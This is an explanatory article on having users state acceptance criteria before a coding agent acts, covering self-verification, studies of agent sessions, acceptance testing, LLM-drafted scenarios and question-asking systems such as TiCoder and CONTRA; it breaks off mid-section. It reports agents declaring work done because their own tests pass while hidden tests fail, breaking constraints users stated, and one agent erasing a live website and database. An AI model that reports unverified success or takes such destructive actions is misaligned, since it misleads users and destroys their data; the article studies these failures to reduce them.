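# Eliciting acceptance criteria from users before an AI agent acts

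## What can asking for criteria first prevent?

Eliciting acceptance criteria means asking the user of an AI agent, before the agent starts work, what will count as a correct result. An AI agent is a language model that can act on its user's behalf, for example by searching files, running programs or changing records. Most of the research concerns coding agents, which edit files and run commands to carry out software tasks. A developer types a request, and the agent works alone for a while and then reports what it has done. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers at work, in which the median stretch of agent work lasted about 20 seconds and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

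An acceptance criterion is a condition, agreed before work starts, that the result must meet for the user to accept it. The term is also used outside software. A United Nations glossary entry, ESCWA's *Acceptance Criteria*, applies it to any deliverable that a user, customer or other authorised entity must accept.

Criteria can guard against misreadings, where an agent interprets a request differently from what the user meant, and omissions, where the request leaves out a condition the user cares about. Agents already check their own work before reporting that it is done. This self-verification can find mistakes in carrying out a plan, but it is much worse at finding that the plan answers the wrong request.

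### An example: duplicate customers

Suppose a shop keeps these three records (the example is invented):

| Record | Name | Email address | Last purchase | Mailing list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Silva | ana@x.org | 2026 | subscribed |
| 2 | Ana Silva | ANA@x.org | 2024 | unsubscribed |
| 3 | Ana Silva | silva.a@y.org | 2025 | subscribed |

The user asks an agent to delete duplicate customers. The user considers records duplicates if they have the same email address, ignoring capitalization, so records 1 and 2 belong to one person. Record 3 belongs to another Ana Silva. The user also wants to keep the unsubscription in record 2. The correct result is two customers: ana@x.org, now unsubscribed, and silva.a@y.org, unchanged.

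The agent takes "duplicate" to mean "same name". It keeps the record with the latest purchase, deletes records 2 and 3, confirms that no name appears twice, and reports success. The shop has lost a customer's record, and it will keep writing to someone who asked it to stop.

The misreading caused the loss of record 3, but correcting it would not have saved the unsubscription, which was lost because of an omission. An agent that matched on addresses could still have deleted record 2 as the older of the pair.

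The wording of the criterion also matters. "No address appears twice" fairly states what the user means by a duplicate, but the agent's one remaining record satisfies it, as would an empty table. To catch the error, a criterion must also cover what has to remain, for instance that every address in the old table still appears in the new one.

### Why the agent's own check passes

The agent in the example based both its deletion and its check on the same reading of the request. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general case. An agent receives a specification S and forms an interpretation of it, Ŝ. It writes both a program and tests from Ŝ, then revises its work until the program passes. If Ŝ differs from S, the program can pass the tests even though neither matches S. The agent is then sincere when it reports success, because the check did run and pass.

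Further checks of the same sort do not help. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls this pattern confirmatory self-testing. An agent tests a solution it has already chosen but never checks whether the conditions it has assumed follow from the task. In eight of 16 faulty checking programs, the agent had tried only solutions that its own unjustified condition already allowed. Likewise, the Ana Silva agent could run its check on a thousand more names without learning anything about addresses.

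An independent checker would do better only if it had information beyond the request. The words "delete duplicate customers" fit both readings, so a second agent given only those words might well accept the one-record table. Sion and April call the difference between what people need and what the specification states the requirement gap, and argue that verification alone cannot close it, so a person has to approve what the checks will demonstrate.

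Experiments show that a coding agent's own tests can be a poor guide to whether its code works. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 software projects, and graded the code with tests hidden from the agents. The agents declared requests done once their own tests passed, but code that passed was only slightly less likely to fail the hidden tests. When asked to judge finished code, the agents were right 53% of the time. In *FeatureArc* (2026), 73.8% of development stages ended with the agent's own test passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The rate was somewhat higher, at 54.9%, when the agent's tests were aimed at every criterion. The order of work may also matter. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found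 that tests a model writes after faulty code tend to repeat the code's faults, and detect fewer of them than tests written independently.

None of this evidence directly measures misreadings of a user. Hidden tests stand in for a detailed specification, and an agent can fail them through programming errors. Sion and April's experiment did not produce the shared misreading they describe. Given precise specifications for three small services, their agent wrote correct programs in all 15 runs, though its tests were incomplete. The argument for the shared misreading is logically sound, but how often it happens depends on how much the request leaves open, and everyday requests leave open far more than those specifications did.

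Agents don't always ask about an ambiguity, even though they could. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how well coding agents ask for clarification, describes a "silent failure" in which the agent ignores an ambiguity and acts on the most likely meaning, for example by taking "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. This was the most common failure when the agent had a single turn. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a manual review of five cases of ambiguous verbs, in which no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user. Five cases is a very small sample, and some of the models are now old.

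Some evidence suggests that ambiguities surface when a system looks for them before any code exists. Sion and April gave a second copy of the model the specification without the program, and it raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. They had left five points open on purpose in one specification, including how far upper and lower case should count as the same, a question much like whether ana@x.org and ANA@x.org match. The second copy raised that point in most runs, but the agent that wrote the program never did. A model from another company also started from the specification and never raised it, so a fresh look at a specification doesn't guarantee that a model will find an ambiguity.

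### What developers object to in real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 public repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. They looked for episodes of misalignment, meaning breakdowns made visible by a developer's objection or correction. They used GPT-5.4 to identify episodes in each full session and required quotations to support each one. A second pass discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

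GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode by form and cause. An episode could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes. Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of those misreadings to underspecified requests, where the agent filled a gap plausibly but wrongly. One developer asked whether the agent could "paginate" a list. The agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. Another developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question for a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

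Broken constraints were more common, at 38.33%. In these cases the developer had already stated a condition and the agent violated it, so asking for the condition beforehand would have added little. Eliciting criteria does not prevent this, because an agent can break an approved criterion just as it can break an instruction.

Multiplying the two shares for misreadings gives about 12% of all episodes, roughly 1,900, in which an agent misread an underspecified request. This is a poor estimate of the share that asking first could prevent. It may be too low, because a user can also correct a misreading of a clear request if the agent shows its interpretation in time. The labels for causes are also less reliable than the other labels. In a sample of 100, the model matched the experts' labels for causes in 72%, and the experts agreed with each other in only 65%.

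The larger limitation is that these are shares of the breakdowns developers visibly objected to, not of all tasks. If the shop's owner never notices that the second Ana Silva is missing, or restores her record by hand without telling the agent, the breakdown isn't counted. The developers also chose to make their logs public, so they are probably keener on agents and more experienced with them than most users.

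Within those limits, the sessions give little reason to rely on agents to correct themselves. Tang and colleagues could identify a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. In 91.49% of these, the agent corrected the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it did so unprompted. Most episodes took extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust without damaging the system, but eleven did damage that was hard to reverse.

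Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of episodes involving misread intent showed no significant trend in code editors or on the command line. Misreadings therefore seem to be getting rarer along with other failures, though the study's data cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of changes in who uses them and for what.

The worst outcomes can have causes outside the request. Fortune (2026) reported that an engineer's coding agent, which was only supposed to clean up duplicates, erased a live website, including a database with years of course data. The root cause was a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Agreeing on the meaning of "duplicate" would not have prevented this, but showing the engineer a list of what would be deleted might have.

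Baumann and colleagues report rates per turn, meaning one user message and the agent's response to it. The September 2026 version of their dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its output in 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

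Baumann and colleagues count any correction, rejection or report that something does not work as pushback. A correction may simply mean that the user has changed their mind, so the figure of half of all turns does not measure misreadings. The study's classifier agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool, and users who abandon an agent's work entirely may leave no session to collect. The two studies are also not independent, since 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions come from the first release of SWE-chat.

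Claude Code can draw up a plan before it edits anything. In SWE-chat, the step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all agent actions but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupts. Users who see a plan evidently redirect the agent before it changes any code.

### The catch rate

The catch rate is the share of misreadings that the user corrects before the agent starts work. For that to happen, the agent's question or document has to expose the misreading, the user has to notice it, and the correction has to be right. The catch rate is the product of three probabilities:

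catch rate = P(exposed) × P(noticed, if exposed) × P(corrected rightly, if noticed)

Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Out of 100 misreadings, the agent's question exposes 80. The user notices 40 of those and corrects 36 properly. The other 64 go ahead, including 20 that the question did not expose, 40 that the user overlooked and four that the user corrected wrongly.

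The example of the duplicate customers illustrates each failure. If the agent asks only "Shall I delete the duplicates?", the user says yes and the misreading stays hidden. If the agent writes "I will match customers by name" in the ninth line of a plan, the misreading is visible, but the user may skim past it. A user who notices it may reply "match on the email address", but an agent could follow that literally, treat ana@x.org and ANA@x.org as different, and delete nothing.

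A catch rate cannot exceed its smallest factor. In the worked example, perfect exposure would raise the rate only from 0.36 to 0.45, whereas getting users to notice 90% of what they see would raise it to about 0.65. A more thorough document can even lower the rate if its length reduces attention more than it increases exposure. Noticing is also the factor that designers control least, and a survey of 203 developers bears on it. The formula does not cover omissions, because a user can approve a correct reading of "duplicate" and still forget the unsubscription.

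Asking takes time, attention and mental effort from the user, whether or not the agent had misread anything. This user burden differs among the main ways of asking.

With acceptance tests and behaviour scenarios, the user helps to write concrete cases with their expected results, as in behaviour-driven development (ISTQB, *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, 2019). For example, a case might state that if two customers have the same name but different addresses, both remain. With judged examples, the agent picks a case whose answer depends on how the request is read, such as records 1 and 3, and the user says whether they are duplicates. With a specification-first workflow, the agent drafts a specification of the whole clean-up and must get the user's approval before starting. With a restatement, the agent says in its own words what it takes the request to mean ("I will keep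 one record per name"), and the user confirms or corrects it.

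## How do acceptance tests and scenarios bring out what users want?

An acceptance test is an executable check that a result meets an acceptance criterion. To write one, someone has to pick a particular case and decide what should happen in it. People who interpret "delete duplicate customers" differently are likely to discover this when they have to decide whether two entries named Ana Silva should both stay in the table. Software teams have worked from such cases for more than twenty years, so most of the evidence concerns customers and developers, and only the most recent studies involve AI.

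### From a request to a test

In acceptance-test-driven development (ATDD), customers, developers and testers agree on acceptance tests before anyone writes the code. The strict version of the rule, as given in the University of Calgary's *Executable Acceptance Test Driven Development*, is that a team writes no code for a new feature until an automated acceptance test for it fails. The test fails at first because the feature doesn't exist yet. For the shop's request, the steps would be:

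1. The customer, a developer and a tester discuss the request. Pugh, in *An Introductory Acceptance Test*, calls these three people the triad. The developer might ask what makes two records duplicates.
2. They turn the answers into examples with expected results, such as "two Ana Silvas with different addresses both remain".
3. A developer connects the examples to the program so that a computer can run them.
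4. The developers build the feature until every example passes.
5. They demonstrate the result to the customer, who accepts it or comes up with another example.

With an AI agent, the user takes the place of the customer and the agent does the work of the other two. In either case, the order of the steps is important because expected results written before the program exists can't be copied from its behavior.

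Much of the research used FIT (Framework for Integrated Test), a free tool devised by the programmer Ward Cunningham that runs tests written as ordinary tables. A FIT-style table for the shop might look like this:

| name A | address A | name B | address B | same customer() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Silva | ana@x.org | Ana Silva | ANA@x.org | yes |
| Ana Silva | ana@x.org | Ana Silva | silva.a@y.org | no |
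| Ana Silva | ana@x.org | A. Silva | ana@x.org | yes |

Each row is one test. The first four columns hold the inputs, and the parentheses in the last heading mark that column as the expected result. A developer writes a short piece of code, called a fixture, that passes each row to the program. FIT then colours the result green if it matches the table and red if it doesn't.

A program that matches customers by name gets the second and third rows wrong. The third row is easy to leave out, but without it, a program that required the same name and address would pass. The table has no column for the mailing list, so a program can pass every row and still lose a customer's unsubscription from it.

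### Scenarios in everyday language

Behaviour-driven development (BDD), which uses short scenarios as examples, grew out of Dan North's work teaching programmers to write tests before code. They kept asking him where to start, what to test and what to call their tests. In a March 2006 article, he recalled that many of these questions went away once he talked about "behaviour" instead of "tests". A test then became a sentence about what the program should do. Toward the end of 2004, his colleague Chris Matts, a business analyst, remarked that this was just like analysis, the work of finding out what a customer needs. The two started writing acceptance criteria in the same style.

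Their template has three parts: "Given" introduces the starting situation, "When" the event, and "Then" the outcome. In North's example, a bank customer wants to withdraw cash from a machine. Given that the account is in credit, the card is valid and the machine contains cash, when the customer requests cash, then the machine debits the account, dispenses the money and returns the card. In a second scenario, the account is overdrawn past its limit, and the machine refuses the cash but still returns the card. To fill in the "Given" lines, the writer has to state conditions that people usually take for granted, and each condition suggests another case. Stating that the machine contains cash leads the writer to ask what happens when it doesn't, which North lists as a further scenario.

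ATDD and BDD overlap a lot. ATDD is defined by when the tests are written and who agrees on them, and the tests can take any form, including tables. BDD puts more weight on a shared vocabulary, and some of its advocates care more about the discussion than the tests. Wikipedia's *Behavior-driven development* quotes the consultant Liz Keogh, who defined BDD in 2013 as using examples to talk through how an application behaves. In *The Truth about BDD* (2008), the programmer Robert C. Martin, writing as Uncle Bob, instead emphasised that the wording is rigid enough for a tool to run the requirements as tests. Teams usually write BDD scenarios in a simple language called Gherkin.

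Specification by example, also the title of a book by the consultant Gojko Adzic, is a broader name for these practices. A team and its customer agree on a few key examples and keep them as the specification. Automating the examples keeps the specification accurate, because an outdated example fails. *Given When Then* (Fowler, 2013) presents the three-part template as one style of specification by example.

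Example mapping is a way to organise the conversation. The participants write each rule for a request on a card, put examples under the rule they illustrate, and keep a separate pile for questions that nobody present can answer.

Here are two scenarios for the duplicate customers:

```
Scenario: Two customers have the same name
  Given a customer "Ana Silva" with the address ana@x.org
  And a customer "Ana Silva" with the address silva.a@y.org
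  When the agent removes duplicates
  Then both customers remain

Scenario: A customer has unsubscribed under one of two records
  Given a record for ana@x.org that is subscribed
  And an older record for ANA@x.org that is unsubscribed
  When the agent removes duplicates
  Then one customer with the address ana@x.org remains
  And that customer is unsubscribed
```

The first scenario exposes the "same name" misreading because its writer has to decide what goes in the last line. An agent that matched on names would write that only one customer remains. The word "duplicate" in the request prompts this scenario, since the obvious question is what it means.

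Nothing in the request prompts the second scenario, so it appears only if somebody thinks of unsubscriptions, perhaps because a tester asks what else differs between the two records to be merged. Using complete rows from the real table would help, since everyone would see the mailing-list column, which examples cut down to a name and an address would leave out.

North wrote that a system behaves correctly if it fulfils all of its acceptance criteria. That is true only if the criteria are complete. He also warned that tests give a false sense of security if they don't fully describe the system's behaviour.

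### Do examples help people understand a request?

The best experiments on this question gave FIT tables to students. In *Talking Tests* (2007), Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues recruited 15 final-year master's students at the University of Trento. The students answered six questions about the requirements of a library system, to which the researchers had added ambiguities from a real project. One group had FIT tables for three of the requirements and only text for the other three. A second group had the reverse, so every question was answered both with and without the tables.

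In one requirement, the software calculates a member number by adding the day, month and year of birth, then subtracting the number of letters in the member's name. If another member already has that number, it subtracts one more. The students had to find the number for Tino D'amico, born on "5 April '93". To reach the correct answer, 1991, they had to work out whether the year meant 93 or 1993, and whether the apostrophe counted as a letter.

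This question could detect only one of the two ambiguities. If the apostrophe counts, the number is 5 + 4 + 1993 − 11 = 1991. If it doesn't count, the result is 1992, but a member already in the system has that number, so the software subtracts one and gets 1991 again. A student could therefore misread the rule about apostrophes and still get full marks. An example can distinguish two readings only if they lead to different results, and finding such an example takes some care.

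The students answered 27 of 45 questions correctly (60%) with FIT tables and 8 of 45 (18%) with text alone, which makes the odds of a correct answer about seven times higher with the tables. Most of the benefit came from three of the six questions. On the question about the member number, six of the eight students with tables were right and none of the seven without them. On two other questions, the tables made no detectable difference. The overall significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the 90 answers as independent although only 15 people gave them, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

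The students took only slightly longer with the tables, at 8 minutes 23 seconds per question compared with 7 minutes 48 seconds without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a modest real difference.

*The Use of Executable FIT Tables to support Maintenance and Evolution Tasks* (Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues, 2008) reports a second experiment, in which 13 master's students changed two existing programs. One managed the sale of coffee and tea in an office, and the other kept a student's exam record. Each student worked on one program with FIT tables they could run and on the other with text alone. Code written with the tables passed about 60% of a separate set of tests used for grading, against a little over 40% for code written without them (p = 0.03, one-tailed). The time taken differed significantly on only one of the eight tasks,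 where the median was 8 minutes with tables and 18 without. The students could run the tables as they worked, so some of the benefit may have come from finding programming errors rather than from understanding the request better.

In *Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues describe two experiments with students in Trento and Turin, where they again found better understanding without significant extra effort. In *Are Fit tables really talking?*, Ricca, Di Penta and colleagues describe three more experiments, in which the benefit varied substantially with the developers' experience. *Guidelines on the use of Fit tables in software maintenance tasks* (2008) draws on eight experiments and reports larger benefits for experienced developers and complex requirements, and smaller ones for web applications and for programmers working in pairs.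 Pairs may benefit less because they already clear up some ambiguities by talking to each other.

In all of the experiments with detailed results, somebody who knew the intended behaviour had written correct tables, and the measured time does not include writing them. The experiments therefore show that correct examples help the person doing the work to understand what is wanted. An agent might benefit similarly from examples its user has settled. But when the agent writes the examples, the user has to notice any that are wrong, which none of these students had to do.

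### Can customers write the tests?

In *Suitability of FIT User Acceptance Tests for Specifying Functional Requirements*, Melnik, Read and Maurer (2004) studied whether tests can replace a written specification. Student teams at two Canadian institutions received FIT tests as their functional specification and had to build software that passed them. According to Ricca and colleagues, the students worked unsupervised for two weeks, and all of them had the FIT tables. Because no group worked from text alone, the study is better evidence on whether developers can work from such tests than on how much the tests help.

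Melnik, Maurer and Chiasson (2006), in *Executable Acceptance Tests for Communicating Business Requirements*, found that customers who worked with an IT professional could use executable tests to communicate and check requirements, but that an average customer might have difficulty learning the technique. For people using agents, help from a partner may matter as much as the test table. An agent could at least ask, "What should happen to these two records?" Answering that is easier than designing a set of tests alone.

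Evidence from companies is thinner. *Acceptance test-driven development*, published by the Project Management Institute, a professional association, describes a case in which rework fell from 60% to 20% of the team's time, doubling the time left for new features from 40% to 80%. However, this is a single case without a comparison group, and advocates tend to report their successes. Park and Maurer (2009), in *Communicating Domain Knowledge in Executable Acceptance Test Driven Development*, studied a large team at a software company, but their data were qualitative and cannot provide an effect size.

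James Shore had coordinated the FIT project and introduced the tool to his consulting clients, but in 2010 he stopped recommending it. *The Problems With Acceptance Testing* (Shore, 2010) explains that customers were supposed to write the examples but weren't interested, and the job usually went to testers, which defeated the purpose. Customers often could not understand tests that other people had written, and did not trust them. The automated tests were also slow, broke easily and became a burden to maintain.

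Shore stopped using the tool but still asked business experts for concrete examples when a topic was particularly complex, and only then. Customers also sat with a programmer to look at finished work and ask for changes on the spot.

Adzic (2010), in *are tools necessary for acceptance testing or are they just evil*, replied that he had never really expected customers to write anything themselves. He had been fairly successful at persuading them to join workshops, where they discussed examples that the team later turned into tests. Alternatively, a team could discuss the key examples with customers, write the detailed tests on its own, and then ask the customers to verify them. Most people he had spoken to took six months to a year to realise that acceptance testing was about communication, not tools.

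Adzic and Shore both value concrete examples from customers, and both had seen teams leave the tests to testers. They disagree about whether automating the tests is worth the effort. Adzic thought it was, because automated tests remain reliable documentation and provide an impartial check on whether a feature is done. Both reported their own experience and that of people they knew, without measurements. Shore's account carries some extra weight because he had helped build the tool he criticised.

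Correct tables helped the students in Trento a great deal even though they had no conversation with a customer, so conversation is not the only source of the benefit. The tables did need an author who knew the right answers, and in a software team the author gets those answers by talking with the customer. Adzic (2007), in *who should write acceptance tests*, likewise held that a customer or business analyst must define the tests, and reported that developers who wrote them alone made them too technical.

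### When an AI drafts the scenarios

A language model can write scenarios in seconds, so customers don't have to do the task that Shore's customers avoided, but it doesn't supply the knowledge they would have brought. An agent that drafts scenarios from the shop's request alone has to guess the expected results, and scenarios based on the "same name" misreading will pass, just as the agent's own check did.

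The draft gives the user something concrete to object to. A user who reads that one of the Ana Silvas will disappear can stop the agent in time. But the user has to read tests that someone else wrote, and Shore's customers often didn't understand or trust such tests. Adzic's customers also verified tests written by others, but they had discussed the key examples first, so they knew what to look for.

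A draft can also include cases that the user has forgotten. In *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models*, Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues (2025) describe an example from Critical TechWorks, an automotive software company. Their tool, AutoUAT, used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to write Gherkin scenarios from short descriptions of features. One feature was a switch that lets users allow or refuse the collection of their app usage data. The description covered what should happen when the user turned the switch on or off. The model wrote scenarios for both, then added two in which the server fails to register the change. In these, the switch must not move, and the user must see an error message. The employee who had asked for the scenarios said that the team had not been considering an error case, and that they created an error screen as a result.

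These extra scenarios serve the same purpose for the switch as the unsubscription scenario does for the shop. A model was trained on many descriptions of software and can suggest how such features commonly go wrong. It is less likely to suggest a condition that depends on one company's habits, such as keeping unsubscriptions in the older of two records.

Over two months, employees used AutoUAT 166 times. In 65 of those cases they answered a question about whether the result was useful, and in 62 (95%) they said yes. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. Six experienced product owners, whose job includes writing feature descriptions and acceptance tests, tried the tool for 15 minutes and rated its output 8 out of 10 on average. These are good results for a drafting aid, but a scenario can seem useful and still contain a misreading. The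 researchers did not count the misreadings in the drafts or how many of them the employees corrected.

Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, looked more closely at the faults in such drafts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each turn 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin, for 60 specifications in total. Ten University of Ottawa students familiar with BDD assessed 12 specifications each, which gave two assessments of every specification and 120 overall.

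The students rated the specifications mostly or fully complete in 94.2% of assessments and mostly or fully clear in all of them. In 91.7%, they judged that the draft would save significant time or more, though nobody timed them. But 64 of their 105 comments named possible faults, and every student reported at least three. A draft can evidently seem very good overall and still need correcting.

One provision required inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid "on the basis of the assumption" that it is at 20 °C. The AI's draft required the liquid to be at 20 °C. At any other temperature, the system would display a warning and refuse to record the measurement. Both reviewers objected to the warning, which the law does not mention. One of them also noticed that the AI had misread the provision, since the inspector can measure the liquid at its current temperature and calculate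 its volume at 20 °C. The scenario revealed the mistake because it described what would happen when an inspector tried to measure a liquid that was not at 20 °C.

Another draft, on labels for imported food, left out the required phrases "Imported by" and "Imported for" and their French equivalents. The students made 25 comments about omissions (missing requirements, steps, or variants of a product or action), 16 about irrelevant or invented content, and five about misinterpretations. Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk, because software can pass every test while breaking a rule that no test covers. They expect reviewers to spot invented content more easily, which seems plausible because it is on the page, but the study didn't test this.

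The study cannot provide a catch rate because it had no complete list of faults to compare with the comments. Unlike many users, the students were trained in Gherkin, were paid to review and could compare each draft with the text of the law. The shop's owner has no such text for the unsubscription rule, which exists only in the owner's head and may not come readily to mind.

Reading the drafts also takes work. The legal provisions averaged about 141 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the specifications averaged 273, so a reviewer who compares the two reads roughly three times as much text as the provision alone. A three-word request can expand by a much larger factor.

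Other studies also find that AI-written scenarios are better in form than in coverage. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in which models produced scenarios with largely correct syntax but varying completeness. In one, which included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, every model had trouble covering negative paths, where something goes wrong or the system should refuse. Newer models may do better. People have a similar weakness. Adzic (2007) observed in *sell tdd* that acceptance tests rarely check edge cases, so a user reviewing a draft may well miss the same cases as the model.

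An approved scenario still has to become a test that a computer can run. In the second part of their study, Ferreira and colleagues used Test Flow to convert 50 scenarios into executable tests. All 50 tests had valid syntax, but only 30 accurately reflected the scenario on the first attempt. Twelve more were usable once the model received missing context, four needed a correction of less than one line, and the other four were not worth repairing. The researchers had chosen feature descriptions of medium to high quality, so vaguer ones might produce worse results. A user who approves a plain-language scenario has not checked the test code generated from it, and many users would not be able to check that code themselves.

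How much of Adzic's reply still holds depends on whether the agent asks the user anything before it drafts. His customers did not need to write the tests because they had already decided the key examples. An agent could likewise first ask whether the two Ana Silvas are one person and what should happen when two records disagree about the mailing list, then write the detailed scenarios from the answers. The user would answer two questions and check the draft against those answers. Neither Ferreira and colleagues nor Hassani and colleagues tested this, since their models went straight from a written text to finished scenarios.

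## Can users correct an agent by judging examples?

Before an agent can ask its user about key examples, it has to find examples that distinguish the possible readings of the request. One way is to have a language model write several programs for the same request, then look for an input on which the programs give different results. Such an example is a discriminating test, because the user's answer rules out some of the programs.

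The best-known system of this kind is TiCoder (Test-driven Interactive Coder). *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, and *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial with programmers.

### How TiCoder chooses a question

TiCoder works on one function at a time, as follows:

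1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs from the user's request.
2. The model also writes a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output.
3. TiCoder runs every program on every test and records which ones pass.
4. It picks the test that best divides the programs and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
5. The user answers yes, no or undefined.
6. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that pass. After "undefined", it keeps them all.
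7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it reaches a set number of questions or has no tests left, then returns the tests the user approved and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

"Undefined" is for tests that have no right answer, such as a proposed value for the square root of −4 when the function is meant only for positive numbers. Answering yes or no to such a test would give no information about which program the user wants.

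Both papers include a request for a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The request leaves the number of sequences open, so some candidate programs accept "aa_bb_cc" and others don't. TiCoder asks the user whether the function should return true for that text. If the user wants exactly two sequences, they answer no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts the text.

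To choose a test in step 4, Fakhoury and colleagues use this rule:

score(t) = min(P, F) / max(P, F)

P is the number of remaining programs that pass test t, and F is the number that fail it. The score is 1 if the programs divide evenly and 0 if they all pass or all fail. An even split is useful because TiCoder can't predict the user's answer, and either answer eliminates half of the programs.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) derive the same preference from information theory in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*. If every candidate is equally likely to be the right one, the most informative yes/no question divides them in half. If the answer would be yes for a share p of the candidates, the question provides −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which peaks at one bit when p is a half. Questions with more possible answers can provide more information, but they give the user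 more to read and compare.

The ranking rule ignores programs that crash on a test, so TiCoder can ask a question whose answer eliminates no programs. In one case that Fakhoury and colleagues describe, the top-ranked test gave an empty list to a function that was not meant to handle one. Of 80 candidate programs, eight passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73. The right answer was "undefined", so TiCoder could not discard any of the candidates.

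### Eight programs for the duplicate customers

Suppose a model writes eight programs for the shop's request. Five match customers by name and three by address. Of those three, two ignore capitalization and one doesn't. All eight keep the record with the latest purchase and ignore the mailing list. Here are three tests that TiCoder might consider:

| Proposed result | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score | Information |
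|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records 1 and 3 both remain | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.95 bits |
| Records 1 and 2 become one | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.54 bits |
| ana@x.org stays subscribed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

TiCoder asks about records 1 and 3 first. The shop's owner says that both should remain, which corrects the misreading by removing the five programs that match on names. The second test now splits the remaining programs two to one, so its score rises to 0.5. The owner says that records 1 and 2 should become one, which settles the capitalization question by removing the program that treats ana@x.org and ANA@x.org as different.

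The figures in bits assume that all eight programs are equally likely to be right. Five of them match on names because of how the model tends to write programs, so the chance that the owner wants to match on names isn't necessarily 5 in 8. Kobalczyk and colleagues chose equal weighting deliberately, because what a model tends to write may differ from what the user wants.

Both surviving programs still lose the unsubscription. The third test would reveal this, but it scores 0 because all of the programs agree.

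### When every program makes the same mistake

Now suppose that all eight programs match on names. They all fail the test about records 1 and 3, so its score is 0. No other test can separate programs that match on names from programs that match on addresses, because none of the eight match on addresses. A system that asks users only about cases where its programs disagree will never ask about records 1 and 3. The more consistently a model misreads a request, the less likely such a system is to expose the misreading.

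TiCoder's published procedure has a small chance of exposing a mistake that all eight programs share. It continues until it runs out of questions or tests, so it may reach a test with a score of 0 if no better test is left. If the owner's answer contradicts all eight programs, TiCoder discards them and returns an empty list, which is at least a clear sign that something is wrong. But this requires the model to have generated that test, and it may not have done so if it interpreted "duplicate" as "same name".

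*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this approach misses. It used a benchmark of 419 programming requests with gaps, each with a list of the questions an agent ought to ask, and 80 requests without gaps. One method it tested was ClarifyGPT, a 2024 system that samples several programs and asks questions based on where they disagree. With up to five questions per request, ClarifyGPT asked between 18% and 37% of the needed questions, depending on the model. Only 14% to 20% of the questions it asked were needed.

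These low figures may have causes other than the shared mistake. Programs can also disagree because one has a bug, and a question about a bug uses up part of the limit. ClarifyGPT may also fail to turn a disagreement into a well-aimed question. It did best with GPT-5-mini and worst with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model. A stronger model might write more uniform programs and so leave fewer disagreements to find, but the study didn't test this.

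CONTRA, Fang and colleagues' method, starts from questions instead of programs. For the shop, it might generate the question "What makes two customers duplicates?" and two plausible answers, the name and the address. It then has the model write three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more of the name programs agree on one result and two or more of the address programs agree on a different one. This works even if the model would otherwise always match on names, because CONTRA also makes it write programs that match on addresses.

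CONTRA found 35% to 44% of the needed questions, and 36% to 59% of the questions it asked were needed. That is a clear improvement, but it still missed more than half of the needed questions, and it can't ask about anything the model didn't identify as a question. For example, if the model doesn't identify what to do when two merged records disagree about the mailing list as a question, the unsubscription is still lost.

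The better questions also made little difference to the finished code. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs passed the benchmark's tests, compared with 64.0% for ClarifyGPT and 62.5% when the researchers let the model choose between asking and coding. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gain over letting the model choose was 1.2 points. Perhaps the models' default guesses were often right, or the models failed to follow the answers they received.

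### What happened when programmers judged tests

Fakhoury and colleagues ran their study with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia according to their table of participants. Each had to find the correct program among five, or say that none was correct. The programs came from GPT-3.5 and a benchmark, and four of the five had bugs.

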